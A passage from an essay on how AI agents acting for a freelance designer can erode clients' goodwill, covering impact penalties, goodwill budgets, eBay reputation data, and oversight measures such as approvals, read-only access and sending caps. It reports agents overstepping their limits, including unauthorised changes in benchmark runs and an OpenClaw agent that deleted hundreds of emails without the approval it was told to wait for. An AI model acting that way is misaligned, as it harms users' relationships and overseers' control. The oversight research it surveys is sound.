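Doing nothing is a poor baseline when somebody is waiting for an answer. Suppose a client asks whether his posters will be ready by Friday, and silence would lower the chance of a later reply from 0.80 to 0.60. A helpful answer that kept it at 0.80 would differ from silence by 0.20 and receive a penalty of 0.40. A rude answer that lowered it to 0.60 would receive no penalty, because silence would have done the same harm. Counting only losses would remove the penalty on the helpful answer, but the rude one would still not be penalised.

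Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline it can spill coffee on the seats without penalty. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say one is hard to define for every task. A default is probably easier to define for email, where it could be a brief, polite acknowledgement. The agent would still need to recognise when a message calls for one.

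Stepwise inaction can also let through a long series of small losses. Suppose each reminder is worth 0.05 and lowers the chance of a later reply by 0.02, with no risk to the account. The average change is 0.01 and the penalty 0.04, so the agent sends it. Ten reminders lower the chance from 0.80 to 0.60, and forty lower it to zero. The agent would send the fortieth on the same terms as the first, because each comparison starts from whatever goodwill is left. This would be fine if every bit of goodwill were worth the same, but a client's last bit of patience is probably worth much more to the designer than his first. (A limit on the total is a separate idea.)

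With a hidden score, the penalty could be zero for every message except the one that triggers the ban, because the account would have recovered if the agent had stopped after any earlier message.

### Other people's interests

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. This works fairly well for the marketplace account, which the agent and the designer share. It works badly for whether the printer will still fit in a rush job when the designer rings him, because the agent never rings anyone.

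In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had an agent take into account the rewards that others could expect after it finished. A "caring coefficient" sets how much those rewards matter compared with the agent's own. One version counts only the harm done to others, so the agent gets no credit for leaving them better off. Another gives each person a separate coefficient.

The idea was tested in a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with a single key. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key and scored −24. The second agent couldn't finish and scored −123. With a coefficient just above 1/90, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other's by 90. Once the coefficient passed 1, the first agent let the other go first, which lowered its score by eight more points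 and raised the other's by eight.

Much considerate behaviour takes as little effort as returning the key. The designer's agent could hold a non-urgent message until morning with almost no inconvenience to her. But too high a coefficient can be harmful. In another example, an agent took a longer route to avoid walking through someone's garden. When the researchers raised the owner's coefficient tenfold, it spent 50 points on a fence that also forced a third agent to take a longer route. An agent that gave this much weight to one client might delay everybody else's orders to please him.

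A client's welfare also differs from his opinion of the designer. He would be better off if he never had to pay her, so an agent that gave his welfare enough weight might stop sending her invoices. The researchers leave open how an agent could learn what other people value, or compare one person's gain with another's loss.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) took a related approach with programs that plan a whole sequence of actions in advance. They defined side effects by their impact on other agents' ability to act. This definition covers a printer who misses another job because the designer's agent booked him unnecessarily, but not a printer who simply likes the designer less.

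### Changes in what people believe

An agent can damage goodwill or reputation without changing anything physical. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended the research to epistemic side effects, which are unintended changes in what others know or believe. For example, someone who sees a friend pick up her car keys infers that she is going out. Similarly, the architect who received a third reminder inferred that the designer had forgotten their conversation. Klassen and colleagues' method avoids some of these effects in certain cases, and they describe the rest as an important challenge.

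Keeping people's beliefs accurate can conflict with protecting the designer's standing. If her printer learns that the agent wrote her condolence note, she loses goodwill. Penalising the agent for lost goodwill would give it a reason to hide its part in the note, while penalising it for false beliefs would give it a reason to admit it. Penalising false beliefs seems to me the better rule for agents in general, though it would sometimes leave the designer worse off.

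### Tests with language models

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly measure side effects without trying to penalise them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked separately whether each agent had achieved the goal and whether it had changed anything without authorisation. In 12.8 per cent of the successful runs, the agent had also made an unauthorised change. For example, an agent might move a meeting as asked but also send new invitations to outside partners, or answer a customer but also add an unrequested comment to an internal ticket.

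The models did worst on ambiguous requests, acting without asking in 38.8 per cent of those tasks despite instructions to ask. A stricter confirmation policy cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but it also lowered the share of goals they achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points.

The benchmark measures whether an action was permitted, not whether it took options away from the user, so it would pass an annoying reminder that the designer had asked for and fail a harmless extra comment. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent finishes a task but causes unintended harm. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) includes actions that look harmless until a checker reconstructs the state of the system around them. An agent would need to do the same kind of reconstruction to calculate a useful penalty.

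In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a penalty modelled on AUP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or betraying people. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each rated the possible actions on a different concern, such as honesty or trust. An action's penalty was the total difference between its ratings and those of the least harmful action available. These ratings replace AUP's estimates of attainable goals, which are hard to calculate outside a gridworld.

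They also adjusted the weight during play to keep avoidable violations near a chosen target. In one game, which they ran ten times for 100 steps each, the averages were:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

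A moderate penalty therefore prevented many violations with little or no loss of reward, while a strict one reduced the reward substantially. But the agent had help from separate calls to Sonnet, which counted the violations in every available action. The researchers used those counts both to choose the baseline and to measure the harm. The designer's email agent would have no equivalent count of how many clients each draft would offend.

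The method also works only if the agent learns about harm after it happens. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay in learning about a violation only slightly weakens their guarantee, but the agent can't tell an unhappy client who never complains from a satisfied one. With a 10 per cent target, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. If the designer's agent used this rule and started with a weight of 4, it would at first hold back the follow-up email to the poster buyer. After 41 other emails without a complaint, the weight would be 3.59 and the agent would send it, even if several of those 41 had each lost her a client who left without complaining.

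## Treating goodwill as a budget that can run out

An agent that weighs each reminder separately can wear a client down, because it penalizes the fortieth no more than the first. A limit on the total would prevent this. The designer's agent could handle a client's patience much as it handles her money, by keeping an estimated balance, subtracting from it with each request, and stopping before it runs out.

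### How the budget would work

The agent keeps one balance for each counterparty and one for each account on a platform. Every request or reminder lowers the balance by its estimated cost in goodwill. Time raises it again, because people forget small irritations, and so do favours that the designer does in return:

*new balance = old balance − cost of the agent's actions + recovery over time + favours returned*

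The balance also needs a maximum. A client who tolerates three requests a month won't tolerate 360 in a week, even if the designer hasn't contacted him for ten years.

All the agent's tasks draw on the same goodwill. Suppose the designer asks her agent to collect testimonials on Monday, chase missing image files on Tuesday and find clients who will let her photograph their offices on Wednesday. One polite email per client seems reasonable for each task, but the architect gets all three in a week, and perhaps an invoice reminder too. If the designer uses a different agent for each task, the agents need to share one record.

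Mathematicians call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. Someone makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which they make the next, and wants the best result without exceeding a limit on some cost. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration in reinforcement learning, gives the standard form, which for the designer's agent becomes:

*maximise expected task value, subject to expected goodwill cost ≤ budget*

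"Expected" here means averaged over everything that might happen. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that if a single constraint covers many budgets, an agent can exceed the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. The designer's agent might pester the architect and compensate by leaving a chain of shops alone, so it needs a separate constraint for each client. Some versions of the problem limit the probability of overspending instead of the average amount spent. This probably suits clients better, since treating one client considerately doesn't bring back another who has left for good.

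### Six requests to one client

Suppose a client will tolerate three unsolicited requests a month, and there are six that the agent could usefully send him. They range from asking for an introduction to his business partner, worth 10 to the designer, to asking him to follow her on social media, worth 1. The other four are worth 8, 5, 3 and 2. (The numbers are invented.)

With a budget of three requests, the agent sends those worth 10, 8 and 5, for a total of 23. An agent that judges each task alone sends all six, because each is worth something. That brings in 29 at most, and less if the client stops answering halfway through. If he then stops dealing with the designer, she loses a contact worth 23 a month, or 276 over a year. The three extra requests add only 6, so sending them makes sense only if the chance of losing him as a result is below about 2 per cent.

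Phone notifications raise the same problem. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should I send this notification?* that a system which considers only a user's immediate response will always send, because the harm comes later, when an annoyed user switches notifications off. At Twitter, they modelled how each notification would affect the user's behaviour over the following days. Their system sent fewer notifications than the existing one, and people opened a larger share of them and used Twitter just as much.

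### The shadow price

The *shadow price* of a limited resource is the value of the best use given up when one more unit is spent. If the designer's agent uses one of the three requests the client will tolerate on something that isn't on the list, it has to drop the request worth 5. If the client would tolerate a fourth request, the designer would gain 3. Any price between 3 and 5 therefore leads to the same choice as the budget. At a price of 4, for example, the agent sends every request worth more than 4, which are the same three.

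The price is a range here because the agent can only send whole requests. When a budget can change by tiny amounts, the range usually shrinks to a single number. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on AI systems that search for information under several budgets, defines the price in that case as the gain from slightly relaxing the limit.

A cutoff on the value of each request is useful because requests don't arrive in order of importance. If the three least valuable come up first, an agent that only follows a limit of three will send those, for a total value of 6, and have none left for the introduction. With a cutoff of 4, it would wait for more valuable requests and reach a total of 23. But it has to know the cutoff at the start of the month, so it needs some idea of which requests usually come up.

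A program can also learn the price by trial and error. It tries to maximise this quantity:

*task value − price × (goodwill cost − budget)*

The penalty for using up goodwill rises while the program exceeds its budget and falls while it stays within it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) changes the penalty slowly, so the program has time to adapt its behaviour to each new level.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests the method on a simulated factory that can use cheap, dirty energy or more expensive, clean energy and has a limit on its carbon emissions. The learned price rose from zero and settled at about 1.40, near the analytical shadow price of 1.20. Exceeding the limit while the price settles is harmless in a simulation, but the designer's agent would be learning on her actual clients, and if the price started at zero, the agent would begin by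 annoying them. It should start with a price that is too high and lower it cautiously.

### What a reputation is worth on eBay

A goodwill budget is only as accurate as its estimates of what a person's standing is worth and how much each act reduces it. The best measurements come from eBay, where buyers rate sellers in public.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment with John Swanson, a dealer in old postcards who was also one of the researchers. His eBay account had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He created seven new seller identities with no ratings and assembled 200 pairs of similar lots. He split each pair at random, selling one lot under his own name and the other under a new one. The paired lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same information but a different layout, so that buyers wouldn't notice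 the experiment. Swanson gave every buyer the same service.

After twelve weeks, he had sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his established name and 56 per cent of those listed under the new names, excluding two pairs with mismatched starting prices. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise. It passed a one-sided statistical test (p = 0.044), but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to over 18 per cent.

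If the designer sells $15,000 worth of posters a year, a premium of 8.1 per cent would account for roughly $1,100 of that. Some of that $1,100 might come from goodwill rather than reputation. People who had previously left feedback for Swanson made up 24 per cent of the bidders on his lots and 11 per cent of those on the new sellers' lots, counting a person once for each lot. So the researchers couldn't rule out that some or all of the premium came from customers who already knew him.

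The 8.1 per cent is also the value of a whole reputation compared with none. An agent deciding whether to risk one bad rating needs to know the value of a small part of it. To try to measure this, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of their own new sellers, left one or two negative ratings for each, then offered 35 more pairs. Sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and sellers without them sold 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

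A bad rating may still matter more than the study suggests. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and the researchers suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details. The complaints were also brief and came from accounts with no ratings of their own.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers over time and found that after a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent. A designer selling 20 posters a week would sell about 18 the next week instead of 21. Later negative ratings had much less impact, but they arrived 25 per cent faster than the first.

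Ratings weren't assigned to sellers at random, so something else, such as slower shipping, could have caused both the bad rating and some of the lost sales. But if the pattern is roughly right, a goodwill budget should deduct far more for the first bad rating than for the second. The agent should also account for one bad rating making another more likely soon.

### Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit

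Psychologists modeled social standing as a balance long before AI agents existed. Hollander's *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958) set out to explain why a group's leaders seem to follow its norms closely and yet have more freedom than others to break them. He proposed that people earn *idiosyncrasy credit*, a store of good impressions in other members' minds, by meeting expectations and being good at what the group does, and that they use it up when they deviate. When someone's credit reaches zero, the group no longer regards them as a member.

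His model already includes several features of a goodwill budget. A person has a separate balance with every group she belongs to, and each deviation reduces that balance by an amount that depends on how serious and how frequent it is. In his dated examples, publicly supporting Communism would very likely exhaust an American's credit quickly, while growing a beard could be disastrous for one member of a student fraternity and hardly matter for another.

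In the second example, the same act uses up less goodwill when the person has high status, a rule that a simple budget lacks. Resnick and colleagues cite data from ordinary eBay sales that suggest this can be a sensible way to judge people. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71 per cent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had a clean record, and 2.50 per cent did if the seller had one earlier blemish. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one blemish made no detectable difference. Similarly, a client of six years can attribute a curt email from the designer to a bad day, while someone who met her last week may reasonably take it as a sign of what she is like.

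An agent that applied this rule would take more liberties with the people who like the designer most. She does this too, up to a point, but she would notice if an old client sounded hurt.

Hollander also thought that caution could lose a person credit. A leader's status may fall if the group expects new ideas and he plays safe. Similarly, a client who hires the designer for her opinions might think less of her if her agent never raised a problem with his brief because it was saving his patience for something else.

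Hollander's paper presents a theory, not an experiment. It assumes that people have a single level of credit and know what it is, which he called only an approximation. He thought people behave as if this were true, estimating their standing from whatever information they have.

### Whether an agent could estimate the balance

Large companies already estimate how much contact people will accept. LinkedIn used to limit every member to the same number of notifications a day. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) describes how the company learned a separate limit for each member. In randomised tests, these individual limits led to higher engagement than a common limit or limits for broad groups.

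LinkedIn's system for sending marketing emails comes even closer to a goodwill budget. *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (2024) describes how it looks for the most valuable set of emails while limiting how many each member receives and how many people are expected to unsubscribe. LinkedIn can count unsubscribes, which are a fairly good measure of exhausted patience.

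The designer has perhaps forty clients, and none of them can click a button to tell her they are losing patience. She also can't experiment as a platform can. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) suggests estimating a shadow price by raising or lowering a budget by about 5 per cent in otherwise identical groups of users and comparing the results, but she has no two identical architects to compare.

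The agent may still be able to make a rough estimate. It could start from what is usual between a freelancer and a client, then adjust for how long the two have worked together and whether the architect's replies have become slower or shorter. The company that makes the agent could learn from all its customers which requests tend to precede a long silence. These methods wouldn't reveal the conversation over coffee that made a third reminder offensive, but they might stop the agent from sending the architect four requests in a week.

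Estimates can also become outdated because agents use them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out a similar problem for allocating notifications, warns that estimates of long-term value can shift once a new policy changes how many messages people get. A client who receives three requests a month from the designer might happily answer them all. If twenty suppliers' agents each sent him three on the assumption that he tolerates that many, he would get sixty a month, and every agent's estimate would be wrong even though each stayed within its budget.

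Account balances vary more in whether an agent can know them. The daily sending limit on an ordinary Gmail account is public, so an agent can budget for it exactly. A hidden score is harder to budget for. In the invented marketplace described earlier, a limit of five automated actions a day would have kept the account open indefinitely, but the agent had no way of learning that number. When the threshold is hidden, a budget helps only if it is very conservative.

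### Spending up to the limit

An agent can treat a budget as a target. If the client tolerates three requests and only one is worth making, an agent restrained only by that limit will make two pointless ones as well. The mathematics makes this more likely. In *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023), the penalty for spending falls to zero when even the most expensive policy would fit within the budget. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a falling penalty as an advantage because it lets the program concentrate on its reward. That makes sense for a robot with a speed limit, since driving below the limit saves nothing for later, but the designer may later need whatever patience her client has left.

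Budgets that reset on a fixed date make this worse, because leftover requests expire at the end of the month and the agent has a reason to use them just before they do. Cabral and Hortacsu found a similar pattern among eBay sellers, who received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before leaving the site. This may be because a seller who is about to leave no longer needs a good reputation.

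The remedy is to give leftover goodwill a value. The agent could apply a minimum penalty to every request, even when the budget is nowhere near its limit, and keep one request in reserve for the designer. Unused goodwill should also carry over, up to the maximum.

The limit is uncertain too. Suppose the agent believes, but isn't sure, that the client will tolerate three requests a month. Two requests a month bring in 18, or 216 over a year, and the third adds 5. If there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that the third request will drive him away, the agent should stop at two. The designer's agent would have only rough estimates, so it should nearly always stop short of the limit it has calculated.

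The agent may also ignore its budget. Lamb and colleagues tested language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps. The models had budgets for words generated, calls to other software or steps taken, and a message at every turn showed how much was left. Without special training, they went far over these budgets. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model finished 37 per cent of tasks within the limit and the smaller one 19 per cent.

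Training with penalties for overspending helped a lot, but no method produced perfect compliance. Models that received a score of −1 whenever they overspent generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks within it than models that got no reward for overspending. The researchers suggest that the harsher penalty made the models hesitate near the limit. Some hesitation would be useful in an agent that has nearly exhausted a client's patience.

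These budgets were for things a computer can count exactly, and a separate program could also have stopped the models at the limit. A program outside the agent could enforce a goodwill budget too, by tracking the balances and blocking any message that would exceed them. This would prevent the agent from ignoring its budget, but the program would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates of how much goodwill each message uses up.

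### Relationships that don't work like accounts

The agent needs a separate goodwill balance for each counterparty, because one person's patience can't make up for another's annoyance. It may even need several for one person. The printer, for example, might gladly do a rush job but hate discussing prices. More balances would describe him better, but the agent would have less evidence for each.

A friend may also forgive a hundred late replies but never forgive one remark about his divorce. If the budget deducted a fixed amount for each type of act, an agent with plenty of goodwill left might calculate that it could make the remark. Hollander's debits for serious offences partly answer this objection, since a grave enough act can use up all the goodwill at once. It seems safer to forbid insults, lies and breaches of confidence however much goodwill is left, and to use the budget only for acts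 that are acceptable in moderation.

Other requests can increase goodwill, although the budget assumes that every request uses some up. If the designer asks the printer which paper he would choose for a difficult poster, he may be flattered and like her more. She also then owes him a favour, and people often stay in touch through small favours owed. The agent could record such a request as a gain, but then it would have a reason to ask for advice it didn't need whenever a balance ran low. The printer's pleasure also depends on believing that the designer wanted his opinion. A cautious agent would never credit itself for asking a favour and would leave such requests to her.

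The last objection is that nobody should keep accounts on their friends. A friend who found out that the designer's software listed him as having 1.4 requests left would be hurt, even if it had always treated him well. A defender could reply that people do keep rough track of who paid for dinner last time, and that a considerate person notices when she has been asking for too much. But noticing this is part of paying attention to a friend, which the ledger is meant to make unnecessary.

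The objection has little force for poster buyers and the retailer, because neither side expects more than politeness and prompt service. It seems right for close friends, and the designer's agent could do without a goodwill balance for them if it asked them for things only when she had told it to. Clients who have become friends are harder to classify, so she would have to decide about them herself.

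### Budget, fixed penalty or prohibition

In the example with six requests, a fixed penalty of 4 per request has the same effect as a budget of three. The two differ when the month is unusual. The client still tolerates three requests in a busy month, when the six might be worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and in a quiet one, when they might be worth 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The fixed penalty would allow all six in the busy month and none in the quiet one.

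| Month | Budget of three | Fixed penalty of 4 | Both together | No unsolicited requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sends 3, worth 23 | Sends 3, worth 23 | Sends 3, worth 23 | Sends none |
| Busy | Sends 3, worth 27 | Sends 6, worth 45, and may lose the client | Sends 3, worth 27 | Sends none |
| Quiet | Sends 3, worth 7 | Sends none | Sends none | Sends none |

The fixed penalty fails in the busy month, because it doesn't rise as the client's patience runs out. The budget does worse in the quiet month, when it uses up his patience on trifles. Together they avoid both mistakes, at the price of two numbers to estimate instead of one. (A simple cap on messages is a budget in which every message costs the same.)

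A flat prohibition needs no estimates, so neither the agent nor its user can misjudge how much patience is left. Here the designer would give up 276 a year, but she can recover most of that by writing the three best requests herself, which might take her an hour a month. For a handful of important clients, this is probably better than any budget. A budget is more useful when there are too many people for her to write to and each matters only moderately, as with past poster buyers.

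### The nearest existing systems

The research literature doesn't seem to describe any deployed agent that keeps a goodwill balance for its user's contacts, though a company could be using one without publishing it. The notification systems at LinkedIn and Twitter are in use, but they protect a company's relationship with its own members. *TIM* (2024) describes another such system, at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which gives each user a daily quota of notifications and discourages sending many in the same part of the day. A personal agent could similarly space out its requests to each contact, because three in one afternoon are more annoying than three in a month.

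The closest model of a personal agent exists only in simulation. *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar* (Raptis, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) describes an avatar that meets a user's friends in a virtual world while she is busy. Each friend needs a certain amount of her time over the year, in meetings with deadlines, and a late meeting incurs a penalty. Some friends can't be scheduled on the same day, for instance because they dislike each other. The goal is a schedule that frees as much of the user's time as possible. In the simulations, an avatar reduced the penalties for late meetings even when it was available only for a limited time.

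This model limits the user's time but not her friends' patience, so it can represent an avatar neglecting a friend but not pestering one. It also requires the user to spend time after each of the avatar's meetings learning what happened, a condition that a goodwill budget would need too. The researchers assume that without this she would no longer be mentally involved in the friendship, and it would fade into an acquaintance. By the same reasoning, the designer's agent shouldn't raise the printer's goodwill balance for a kind message that the designer doesn't know it sent.

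## Approvals, message limits and delays

A goodwill budget depends on estimates that nobody can check. The designer can also limit her agent without estimating anything, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them, or by capping how many it sends to any one person in a week. These limits are crude because they treat the architect and a chain of shops alike, but she can understand them and enforce them with ordinary software.

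### Read-only access and drafts

An agent with read-only access can view an account but can't change anything in it. AI companies have mostly chosen read-only access for bank accounts. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* links this choice to the risk of full access, now that several banks hold customers responsible for whatever an outside agent does. On 13 November 2026, Google let American users connect their accounts to its assistant Gemini. *Manage money better with AI* (Goel, 2026) quotes Google's assurance that Gemini "can't move, manage, or invest your money". Anthropic makes the same promise in nearly the same words about Claude's new finance feature, according to Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too*. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can't pay bills or change settings in the accounts they connect.

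The designer's agent can't overpay a supplier, insult a client or promise anybody free work if it has read-only access to her bank account and mailbox. Her bank also has less reason to object. The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance* points out that Claude's Plaid connection doesn't allow the independent transactions for which Charles Schwab blocks agents. She can still lose goodwill by acting on bad advice. If the agent wrongly tells her that she has paid the printer, the printer will be annoyed with her. She would also have to write and send every email herself, which is most of what she wanted an agent for.

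The restriction applies only to one connection, and an agent may be able to act through another. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that the agent may use Gmail in its web browser if the user asks it to, even when she has disconnected the Gmail app. OpenAI's finance feature can't spend money, but its Dots agents can shop, according to Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026).

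A looser limit lets the agent prepare things that only the user can send. Anthropic's *Mercury* describes this arrangement for payments. Claude can set up a transfer from an account with Mercury, a financial technology company, but the transfer waits in Mercury for approval. For email, the agent could leave a draft below the client's last message, where the designer would see what he had written. Since she would press "Send" herself, no condolence note could go to the printer without her knowledge.

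Drafts that need her approval can go out late, though. If a client asks on Thursday whether his posters will be ready by Friday, and she is at a trade fair all day, he gets no answer. She may also leave most drafts unchanged, like the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

### Approval before sending

Many consumer agents send messages themselves but ask the user first. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. The user can also let Muse read email without letting it send any. A separate program called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user, who can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.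 Similarly, Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that the French company's agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says an agent and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" before the work starts. The scope settles which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. It also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops. The agent must stay within the scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. In one example, an agent asked to book a trip to London first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours.

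OpenAI's Model Spec counts sending emails as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files, and tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. For instance, a model asked to clean up a mailbox should archive old promotions instead of deleting them. But the designer can't reverse an email that a client has read. The record that OpenAI suggests for an agent's scope has fields for tools, time and cost, but none specifically for how often the agent may write to the same person, so the designer would have to add that in the field for further details. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

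### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told her OpenClaw agent to ask first, and it didn't. She had wanted it to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* draws on her posts on X for what happened:

1. The routine worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she came to trust it.
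2. Her real inbox contained more text than the model could process at once, so OpenClaw compressed the older part of the conversation into a summary.
3. The summary omitted her instruction to wait for approval.
4. The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails.
5. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is poor evidence that the instruction remained in its context after the compression, because she had repeated the instruction in her question.

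Axios later wrote that the agent had deleted files from her Mac, but her own posts describe deleted emails. There is no sign that the incident harmed her standing with anyone whose email the agent removed. The designer's standing with clients might suffer, because a client whose enquiry was archived would get no answer and wouldn't know why.

Yue's instruction was part of the text the model worked from, so it could disappear with the rest of that text. ChatGPT has the same weakness. OpenAI notes that it truncates very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A limit in the software doesn't depend on the model's memory. If Yue had given the agent read-only access, it could have drawn up the same list of suggestions but couldn't have trashed anything. The agent told Yue afterwards that it had written her instruction into its memory as a hard rule.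 That probably makes the instruction harder to lose, but the model still has to follow it.

### Approval by habit

A program that holds every email until the user clicks "Allow" ensures that none is sent without approval, but the user may stop reading the emails before approving them. Axios reports that Meta's executives worried about people approving requests reflexively, and OpenAI warns that confirming trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

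The best numbers come from programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

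Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In an earlier Anthropic study, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, which is a sensible way to supervise coding. It works less well for email, because the client may have read the message by the time the designer notices something odd.

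The experiment may understate how well approval would work for her. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas she would be reading a message to someone she has known for six years. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favor the automated check, which it made the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

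The experiment was too easy in another respect, because the command was obviously dangerous and most of the designer's problems aren't. The third reminder to the architect was polite and accurate, and she could have read it carefully and still approved it. An approval prompt normally shows one message and leaves out that the agent has already written to him twice this week about other things. A better prompt would add a line such as "third reminder in three weeks, no reply to the first two", which might have reminded her of the conversation over coffee.

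She could also approve a plan for the week instead of separate messages. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its single permission requests. Some of this difference is surely because a plan contains more to disagree with. But a list of the week's messages, with the recipient and reason for each, would at least show her that the agent planned to write to the architect four times.

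Anthropic's automated check is not an obvious replacement for her. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Nearly every email is irreversible and goes outside those systems, so a check for email would need other criteria. Even then, it would have no more information about the architect's patience than the guards that researchers have tested.

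### Recipient lists, caps and delays

Other limits work even when the designer isn't paying attention. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, lets them set sending limits and block particular addresses or domains for an agent's mail account. According to Nylas' *Agent email policies*, its system rejects a blocked message before it reaches the email provider, regardless of why the agent tried to send it. Nylas advises developers to write their own checks for anything that depends on context.

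A stricter version would let the agent write only to people on a list. This would have protected the random contacts Chris Boyd's agent spammed, provided he had left them off the list. It wouldn't stop the designer's agent from sending one client another client's quote, because both clients would be on her list. A separate list for each task would stop that, since an agent preparing a quote for one client needs to write only to that client. The drawback is that new people, such as a stranger who asks the designer for a logo, would have to wait for a reply until she added them.

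A cap on messages limits the harm a malfunction can do. With a cap of ten a day, Boyd's agent would have sent ten messages instead of more than 500. A cap also slows the bursts of messages that make a marketplace suspicious, although the designer can't know how low to set it because the marketplace's threshold is hidden. It doesn't prevent a single message from being false, rude or sent to the wrong person.

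A message cap has to take into account how far apart the agent sends its messages. A limit of one payment reminder per client per week would have allowed all three of the architect's reminders, because the agent sent them a week apart. A rule that the agent stops after two unanswered messages would have blocked the third. Applying this rule doesn't require estimating the client's patience, and it counters an agent's tendency to write most often to people who have stopped replying.

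Replies need a cap too, because the pairing requests that the Boxmining writer's girlfriend woke up to were all automatic replies to her own messages. The cap on replies should be looser than the cap on other messages, so that a client with an urgent question can still get an answer after the agent has reached its limit on those.

The agent could also hold each message for an hour before sending it, so that the designer can withdraw it. A delay is most useful when new information is likely to arrive. If the architect pays twenty minutes after the agent has written the reminder, the software can cancel the reminder without troubling the designer. Holding everything written at night until eight in the morning would have given the Boxmining writer a chance to delete the requests before his girlfriend saw them. The queue of held messages also lets the designer see several together and notice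 that three are for the same person.

If nobody looks at the queue and nothing new happens, the same bad message arrives an hour later. A delay is also useless in a live conversation, because a poster buyer with a question will have gone elsewhere by the time the reply arrives. The account owner must also be able to stop the queue from anywhere, which Yue couldn't do from her phone.

### Which of forty messages to read

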